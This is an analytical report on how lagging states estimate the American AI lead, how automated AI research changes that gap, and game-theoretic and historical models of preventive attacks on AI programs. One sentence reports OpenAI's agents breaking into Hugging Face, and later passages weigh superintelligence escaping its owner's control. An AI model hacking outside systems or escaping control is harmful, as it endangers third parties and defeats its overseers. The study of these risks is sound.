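A Chinese analyst should give a think-tank report about as much weight as an American analyst gives an article by a Chinese scholar. The Global Times is right that people move between CNAS and the government, so the report suggests that some future officials are willing to discuss strikes, but it is poor evidence that the government has planned any. Stokes was asking agencies to begin work on the question, which suggests he didn't think they had finished it.

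CNAS doesn't have a single view of the subject either. A December commentary (CNAS, 2025) described a debate ranging from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military pre-emption, and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Other American analysts disagree just as widely. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects treaty limits on AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers an alternative to winning the race. An analyst in Beijing could quote any of these as the American view.

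Americans can make the same mistake with Chinese sources. Unlike Stokes, Rong and Hu never discussed attacks on data centers. But an American could quote their line in PLA Daily about striking first and argue that it reveals more about official thinking than Stokes's report does, because government editors check PLA Daily but not what CNAS publishes.

The Global Times wrote that China would not let the "fantasy" of strikes succeed, without explaining how. An American analyst could take that as a threat or as routine defiance. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, used milder language. It accepted that no major power wants to fall behind, but argued that AI's risks cross borders and that China is open to dialogue. Neither the newspaper nor the center speaks for Xi, and the Global Times article doesn't indicate whether Beijing wants AGI or thinks it is near.

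American statements can also weaken people in China who want more caution. When the AI Action Plan came out, one Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said its opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety measures at home.

### Russia, Europe and other lagging powers

Most governments trail both the United States and China in AI, and few have said publicly how large they think the gap is or what they fear from it. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. Those remarks are old and are weak evidence of how Russia sees the American lead today.

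Russia's nuclear forces give it a reason to wait, because it can tolerate falling far behind in AI as long as it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by disabling another country's arsenal, matters more than who builds it first. According to CNAS (2025), Russia and China are trying to modernize their nuclear arsenals and bring AI into their armed forces. These efforts are consistent with wanting to protect deterrence, but both countries would have other reasons for them.

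European developers trail the best models by perhaps six to 12 months, and analysts have criticized European governments for paying too little attention to frontier AI. But most of these governments are American allies, and Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, so the main worry in Europe is probably dependence on American companies. Governments can respond by buying access, funding their own developers or bargaining. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Anthropic counts it, along with companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among the sources of the American advantage. Amodei has proposed that democracies develop AI as a coalition, which would give allies a share in the lead.

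Some countries other than the two leaders are at least discussing the problem. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian think tank's workshop report, urges governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Its conclusions don't necessarily represent the views of the participants or their employers, so it can't show what any government believes.

Poorer states can download open-weight models and get much of the benefit of AI without matching the leaders' spending. If they attacked American or Chinese laboratories, they would face terrible retaliation and still have no frontier AI industry of their own. Iran did bomb Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States. The attack shows that data centers can become targets in a war and that countries hosting them share the risk,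 but it doesn't show that Iran was trying to slow American progress toward AGI.

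## What automated software engineering does to the estimate

The estimates described so far compare what two countries' models can do now. A government that trails also wants to know how far behind it will be in a year or two, which depends on how fast each side's models are improving. Software engineering is the AI skill most likely to change that pace. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, already do much of the programming at the leading American laboratories.

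### Why coding matters to a rival

A model that gets better at programming can help build the next model. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, observes in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks that would take a person a few hours. Agents can now handle many tasks of that length. Several OpenAI teams have held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance has fallen this year because agents are good at this work, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions.

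Programming skill also carries over to hacking, because fixing a flaw and using it to break in both start with finding it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing. The hard part now is fixing them quickly enough. A foreign government probably runs some of the same software, and it can't tell whether the Americans have reported every flaw they found or kept some for their own use.

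Cyber skill is also easier to see from abroad than most kinds of AI progress. Software companies publish their fixes, so a foreign intelligence service can count them without access to the model that found the flaws. A sudden rise in fixes would suggest better tools, though it could also mean that more people were looking for flaws. Some attacks also become public, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face this summer.

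Officials can also try coding agents themselves. Few ministers can judge a benchmark of graduate-level chemistry, but most ministries have programmers who can give an agent a week's work and check the results. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders put great weight on vivid personal experience, so one trial might impress them more than a year of test scores.

Trying a public model can also mislead officials, because public models block many hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the model that the company released in September: Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1. An official who tried Fable 5.1 could badly underestimate how well Mythos 5.1 can hack.

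### How a change of pace affects the gap

Suppose the leader starts G months ahead. New tools then make the leader progress s times as fast as before, and the follower f times as fast. After t months,

new gap = G + (s − f)t

The table shows what happens over a year if the leader starts four months ahead and doubles its speed. Results are measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's speed (s) | Follower's speed (f) | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | How long ago the leader was where the follower is now |
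|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 months |

The last column is the gap divided by the leader's speed, the kind of lag analysts usually publish. In the first row, that lag doubles from four months to eight, but the gap the follower must close quadruples.

Only the difference between the two speeds affects the gap. Raising Besk's speed from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect as slowing the leader from 2 to 1.5. How quickly the tools spread therefore matters as much as how good they are. A leader that starts four months ahead, speeds up by 30 percent and keeps its tools to itself would be 7.6 months ahead after a year. If it doubled its speed but shared all its tools, it would still be four months ahead.

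The real speeds would change from month to month, and the follower's speed partly depends on the leader's, because a follower can copy methods the leader has already proven. The speed-up in coding would also overstate s, because programming is only part of research. Suppose programming takes half the time in a research project, and agents make it four times as fast. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8, of the original time, so research moves only 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would only double in speed.

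Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Its agents write code faster than its staff can review it, and its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### What the laboratories report

As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

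In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks, is also wary of such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report, cites METR research showing that people find these questions hard to answer accurately.

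Controlled tests avoid that problem but cover less of the job. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, so they don't show how much faster real training has become.

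Models are weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the proposals. It preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model from the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time.

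In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging*). Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26 percent of the research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*).

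OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff work. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, though OpenAI notes that they had more chips to run them on. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

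These figures mostly describe parts of the research process, but the speed of the whole process matters more to a rival. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes AI has significantly sped up its research but does not yet believe the speed has doubled. In a July document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

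If Anthropic's judgment is right and faster research raised the overall pace by the same amount, s would be less than 2. If s were 1.5 and the follower had no speed-up, a four-month gap would grow to ten months in a year. Ten months is probably too high an estimate for China, because Chinese laboratories also use coding agents.

### Time horizons

METR, which is outside the AI companies, tests models on a set of software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Clark lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four.

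METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. It found that Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A rival would therefore lose this evidence just as the models became good enough to worry about. Someone also has to catch the model's failures, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can leave it alone for 16 hours.

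METR's review of Anthropic's risk report points out that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automates it. A foreign analyst who sees that people are still in charge therefore shouldn't conclude that the pace is unchanged.

### Can AI progress sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better models make research more productive, research finds more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better models. The loop sustains itself if

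a × b × c > 1

where a is how much more efficient training becomes as research effort grows, b is how much research effort grows as models improve, and c is how much models improve as training becomes more efficient. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set a at 1. From the way scores on Epoch's index rise with computing power, they estimate c at about 6.5. The value of b must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on Epoch's index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Research would then find enough improvements to raise the score by about one more point, and the cycle could repeat.

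Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop does not seem to be sustaining itself yet. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

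A rival could take too much comfort from this result. The American lead could grow quickly even if the loop never reached the threshold, because American companies are still adding chips and staff, and better models bring in money to pay for more.

A rival could also be alarmed too soon, by mistaking a temporary jump in AI progress for the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost falls by only half. Progress would jump and then slow until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

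A shortage of chips could also limit how much a follower gains from the same tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that training methods have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If so, a country with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power might have equally good coding agents and still progress more slowly, because many of the methods the agents found would be useful only at a scale it couldn't reach. The agents are also expensive to run. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use, uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

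Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of their research spending goes on running agents, and that share is one of the best clues to how much the agents contribute. OpenAI has said the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but it could have started near zero.

### What a foreign service could verify

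*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Companies have also become more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training time or amount of training data for several of their largest models.

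| Evidence | What a foreign intelligence service could check |
|---|---|
| Coding skill of released models | Most of it, by running its own tests |
| METR's time horizons | Those of released models, up to about 16 hours |
| Share of code or research done by AI | Very little without spies or stolen records |
| Speed of research as a whole | Only indirectly, from how quickly better models appear |
| Value of Cunningham and colleagues' b | Almost nothing, because the companies don't publish the data |
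| AI-written code in public projects | A rough count, which misses private code |
| Chips and electricity | Rough totals, but not what the chips are doing |

Anthropic's research index is especially hard to check because the company built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about as much access as its own staff. That would make its figures more credible to Americans, but Beijing would still have to trust the evaluators.

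Public code is the easiest evidence for a foreign service to collect. Programmers recorded about a billion changes in 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and by the middle of 2026 they were recording 275 million a week. A study in Science, described by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that American programmers published there. The share was lower in other countries, which suggests that f was below s in the gap formula, though ordinary programmers may not be typical of people who build AI.

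Counts like these can mislead. Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, points out that businesses use Microsoft's Copilot on private code that outsiders can't see. Cursor, another popular tool, labeled almost none of its work before February 2026, then about a million changes a month through the spring. A foreign analyst who didn't know about the new labels could have mistaken them for a surge in automation.

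### How automation could change a rival's beliefs

A government that dismisses AGI as a sales pitch may find it harder to do so once its own programmers have mostly stopped writing code. Clark reproduces a public statement, signed by chief scientists and founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to control the pace. An official in Beijing could take the statement as evidence that the Americans are worried, or as confirmation that they are about to pull away.

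Chinese readers can see these claims in full, because a Chinese website has published all of Anthropic's June paper in English and in a Chinese translation credited to Claude Opus 4.8. Chinese officials may still discount what American companies say about their own products, as many Americans do.

Automation may convince officials that a rival is moving fast while making its progress harder to follow. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. Such a company would post fewer job ads and have fewer employees who might talk about its work. A secret program that needed only a few leading researchers would be easier to conceal, because colleagues would notice fewer absences. A laboratory can also keep its best agents for its own use, so outsiders would see only the models those agents helped to build. It is unknown how much automation has reduced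 the visible signs of research.

If AI agents do most of the research, the number of chips will limit how much gets done. Anthropic expects computing power to almost entirely determine the pace of AI research if that research becomes fully automated. Chips and power stations would then be the best outward signs of a country's progress, and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to watch them more closely.

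But they are still poor evidence of what a laboratory is doing. In August OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, for security reasons. The computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, and the total in use barely changed. A satellite measuring heat from the data centers would probably have shown nothing unusual, even though OpenAI had sharply cut back the work that a rival would care about most.

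Open-weight tools could reassure a follower, because if Besk's engineers can download a coding agent nearly as good as the leader's, Besk can expect its own research to speed up too. China already has strong tools. The Chinese company MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, about the same share that Anthropic reported for May. The two companies may count differently, but the claim suggests that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in using these tools.

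Open-weight models might not stay close enough to the best closed ones to reassure a follower. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. A follower would have more reason to worry if that gap kept growing, or if laboratories stopped releasing their best coding models.

### American and Chinese ideas of self-improvement

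Many people at the leading American laboratories expect AI to improve itself mainly through software, with coding agents building their own successors. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* how this belief supports the American idea of a race. If the first country to automate AI research gains a permanent lead, China's strengths in manufacturing and adoption hardly matter.

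Qian finds that many Chinese researchers instead think AI must learn from the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes a process in which developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it a body and a way to predict what its actions will do. The system acts, learns from the results and adjusts its model, then repeats the cycle. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that AI can't keep improving on stored data alone, because those data contain only what people have already expressed. Local governments in China have paid for training centers where hundreds of robots practice everyday tasks.

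Chinese AI companies and researchers don't all agree on how important robots are. DeepSeek has shown little interest in them, and Z.ai still treats coding agents as central. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao considers work with robots crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

Self-interest may influence both views. The United States has plenty of chips, so its laboratories have reason to favor a path where computing power is an advantage. China has fewer chips and far more factories, and a slower path through robotics would give it time to improve its chip supply. Qian thinks the Chinese view grew partly out of constraint and partly out of real conviction.

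The idea has also reached China's leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as a machine that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting Xi chaired. The briefing doesn't show that Xi agreed with him, but if Xi did, he could see American laboratories automating their programming and still expect them to progress slowly toward AGI.

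Some Western writers share the Chinese doubts about a fast software loop. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating R&D is not enough to produce superintelligence, because most skills require practice and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice them. Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science.

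Cunningham and colleagues think progress could speed up first in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work lags behind. In that case, a rival would have something to fear even if Reed is right about superintelligence. Much of hacking is also easy to check, because an attack either works or fails. A fast software loop might therefore give the leader a large advantage in cyberattacks long before it produced AI that could manage a factory or command an army well, though no study has shown this.

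The two theories could also lead each government to misread the other. Officials in Beijing who expect AI to need years of physical experience may put s too low, and be badly surprised if the American approach works. Americans may put f too low because they search Chinese documents for mentions of recursive self-improvement and find few. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that it fed records of its agents' work back into training. Like MiniMax, the laboratory never mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think either was hiding anything, since a laboratory can automate its research because doing so is useful, whatever it believes about AGI.

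## Weighing an attack against waiting

After estimating its rival's lead, a lagging state has to decide whether attacking would leave it better off than waiting. Attacking can look better even if neither side wants a war and both have accurate information, because the leader can't convincingly promise not to exploit its future strength.

### Why promises can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states can nearly always find a deal that each prefers to fighting. Suppose Besk and the leader dispute something worth 100. In a war, each would expect to win half of it and lose 10 in the fighting, for a net gain of 40. Any deal that gives Besk between 40 and 60 is therefore better for both than war.

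In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach deals that would avoid war. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by lying about them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and can't commit now to keeping it.

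A growing lead in AI could create a commitment problem. The leader might offer its rival Besk a share of 50 this year and promise the same next year. But if Besk could expect to win only 20 by fighting next year, and would still lose 10 in the war, the leader could cut its share to just over 10, and no court could stop it. Besk can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now, while the odds are even. Fearon's point is that Besk could have this motive even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

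Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. The weaker side accepts a slow shift because it loses less at each step than it would by fighting. If the shift is fast enough, the leading state can't concede enough today to make up for what the other side expects to lose.

### A two-period model

A simple model shows how large and how likely the shift has to be. It divides time into the present and the future, and counts everything the two states are disputing as worth 1 in the present. The other quantities are:

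- p1, the share of the stakes that the lagging state expects to win in a war now
- p2, the smaller share it expects to win after the shift in power
- c, the cost of war in each period
- δ, the weight of the future, which can be more than 1 because the future lasts longer than the present
- q, the chance that the shift happens
- r, the part of the future for which an attack prevents the shift

Suppose the leader offers the lagging state everything today. In the future it will offer only as much as the lagging state could get by fighting, which is p1 − c if power hasn't shifted and p2 − c if it has. Waiting is then worth

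1 + δ[p1 − c − q(p1 − p2)]

If the lagging state attacks, it gets only p1 − c today, but power can shift only during the part of the future that the attack doesn't cover. Attacking is worth

p1 − c + δ[p1 − c − (1 − r)q(p1 − p2)]

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that an attack pays when

δ · r · q · (p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c

The left side is what the attack saves in the future, and the right side is what the state gives up today by fighting.

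Suppose Besk still has a strong army and sets p1 at 0.6, p2 at 0.2, c at 0.1 and δ at 4. It would give up 0.5 by attacking.

| Part of the future the attack protects (r) | Besk attacks if the chance of a shift (q) is above |
|---|---|
| All of it | 31 percent |
| Half | 63 percent |
| A quarter | No value, since an attack never pays |

Besk's decision depends as much on how long the attack's effects would last as on how likely the danger is. A general could talk Besk into an attack that makes it worse off, even if the shift is certain, by promising that bombing will end the leader's program for good when it would really delay the program by a quarter of the period.

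The thresholds also depend on how strong Besk is now and how much the leader offers today. If Besk were already the weaker side, with p1 at 0.4, even a permanently successful attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of a shift were above 88 percent, because Besk would have less left to lose and would do worse in the war. No real leader offers everything, so the thresholds for smaller offers matter too. If the leader offered 0.7 today instead of 1, the first threshold in the table would fall from 31 percent to 13 percent, making an attack much more tempting.

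The model assumes that Besk can't steal the leader's AI models, catch up or use sabotage, that the leader can't retaliate with nuclear weapons or strike first, and that no allies join in. It also assumes that Besk knows all six values exactly, which no real government could. The formula shows which beliefs push a government toward an attack, but nobody could use it to predict one.

### When the leader could choose not to build

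In the model, power shifts by itself, but Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in "Known Unknowns" (2014) that a state usually gains power by choosing to invest in weapons. If its rival could see the investment and would go to war over it, the state would do better not to invest, which would avoid the war. On this argument, preventive war happens mainly when states can't see what others are building.

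A state that can't see what a rival is building may attack over a program that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The United States feared that Iraq was hiding nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq had ended them years before.

This is a serious worry for AI, because satellites can't show whether a data center is training a dangerous new system. A satellite would probably have missed OpenAI's cutback in August, for example. If the leader stopped, Besk might not notice, and the leader has less reason to stop if it gets no credit for doing so.

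Debs and Monteiro also assume that the leading state controls the investment. In the United States, private companies decide what to train, so the government would have to restrain them before a threat from Beijing could have the predicted effect.

### Which state has more reason to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They identify variables that affect the pressure to attack, apply them to three scenarios, and conclude that the probability of war is low. But they think a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI is to attack to prevent a rival's monopoly. RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

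The two-period model suggests that this is because a state with AGI might expect to do well in a war now (a high p1) and to suffer less in it (a low c), but would lose that advantage once its rival caught up. The lagging state is in the opposite position, because it would be attacking a stronger opponent. If China stayed about six months behind, an American government that reached AGI first would have about six months to decide whether to use force. CNAS (2026) recommends that Washington rehearse a similar decision.

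Burdette and Demelash analyze the politics and take the technology as given. Their conclusion depends on whether leaders believe AGI would change the balance of power. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become may make war more likely, but if they keep quiet, they have to hope that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives. Clark thinks most people would choose to inform policymakers, but he doesn't consider that a complete answer.

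RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies how a state might respond if its rival seemed about to reach AGI, focusing mostly on preventive action. It draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. Its main finding is that a leader who doesn't know what AGI will do may imagine the worst and want to act, but may also refuse to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing nobody can state. The study also predicts that the danger will last beyond the arrival of AGI, when others may challenge the winner's new dominance.

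### Does racing invite an attack?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence and be willing to attack it.

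Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: a rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, the United States might keep its project secret, or the rival might believe it could win the race. They think secrecy is probably impossible because the project would be so large. They add that a rival would feel confident of winning only if the race were close, in which case the United States couldn't count on winning either.

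The logic is sound, but at least one exception to it may apply now. Most specialists think Beijing isn't racing to AGI, and many Chinese developers expect to match American models within months. In either case, an attack would be pointless for Beijing. Racing would become more dangerous if Chinese leaders adopted the American laboratories' view of AI and lost confidence in catching up. A rapidly widening American lead could cause both.

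Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on how sudden the advance is. They think only a sudden leap could produce a decisive advantage, because if superintelligence improved military power gradually, rivals could build their own or interfere in time to prevent one.

Two RAND papers use game theory to study the same rivalry. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by working against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain by cooperating. In this game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Repeated rounds usually make cooperation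 easier because a player who cheats can be punished in the next one, but that threat is weaker if one breakthrough could end the contest. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as accidents, misuse and loss of control.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries in which neither can attack the other. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and accelerating means spending less on reducing risks. Each country's payoff depends on whether it reaches AGI first or adopts the technology later. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of going faster.

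Abraham and her colleagues don't discuss preventive attacks, but B in their model is relevant to them. A country that expects to gain nearly as much by adopting AGI second has little reason to fight over who is first. Their model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which may not be true in practice.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. Proof of the other side's restraint could therefore be enough for a state to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by cheating. Which game applies depends mostly on how much danger each government sees in winning, because being first is much less attractive if superintelligence might escape its owner's control.

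### What governments did in earlier cases

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Some Americans called for a war to preserve that monopoly, but the government never started one. NSC 68, a report written after the first Soviet atomic test, rejected preventive war in 1950, partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable. It also estimated that an atomic attack alone wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia. Before the test, American officials had expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, so they saw no need to hurry.

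Burdette and Demelash consider an attack relatively likely in cases like this, but none happened. However, the American monopoly was weaker than it sounds, because the United States had very few bombs in the first years after the war.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October.

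Many American officials regarded China as reckless, so they weren't relying on its good intentions. Their judgment that a Chinese bomb would make only a modest difference mattered more. The model represents this as a small gap between p1 and p2.

Israel came to the opposite conclusion about Iraq. On June 7, 1981, its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had started running it. The attack delayed one route to a weapon, but Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which was harder to detect. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the attack made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb. Iraq had made considerable progress by 1991, when the Gulf War and international inspections stopped the effort. Scholars disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb overall.

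In June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear and military targets in Iran, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, but the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war again, so Iran's reported strikes on Gulf data centers that month don't count as preventive attacks.

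Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. The closest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed rival is from 1969, when the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. China had only a small arsenal, but the Soviets never attacked. The question may also have been meant to frighten China into negotiating.

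None of these would-be attackers trailed its target in the technology at stake. Japan in 1941 is a better comparison for a state that is behind its rival. Its leaders knew that the United States had a far larger economy and was rapidly building up its navy. An American oil embargo would also weaken Japan the longer it waited. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though some of its commanders doubted that it could win a long war.

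Like the oil embargo on Japan, American limits on chip sales give the weaker side a reason to act before the shortage gets worse. But China can make some chips itself, its developers are still releasing models close to the American ones, and it would be attacking a nuclear power. Japan's decision shows that a government may attack despite poor odds if it thinks its position will only deteriorate, but it isn't evidence that China thinks this about AI.

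### Would the lead really be decisive?

Much of the case for attack depends on p2 being very low. Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI will make it that low. He argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state with AGI still couldn't safely invade one with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure from invasion. Even with its enormous advantage, the United States hasn't persuaded North Korea to stop building them.

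To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse. The defender could use decoys, choose weapon locations at random so that even AGI could not predict them, or disconnect its launch systems from outside networks.

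A perfect missile defense would face similar problems, and a state could still deliver its bombs some other way. Fearon suggests it could smuggle them into the enemy's country or leave them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

He thinks debates about AGI go wrong when people assume it could have any power that the laws of physics permit. Under that assumption, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, including one's own. Rendall and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with humans losing control of AI, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason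 not to be certain that deterrence will last, but a government can't use it to estimate the chance that deterrence will fail.

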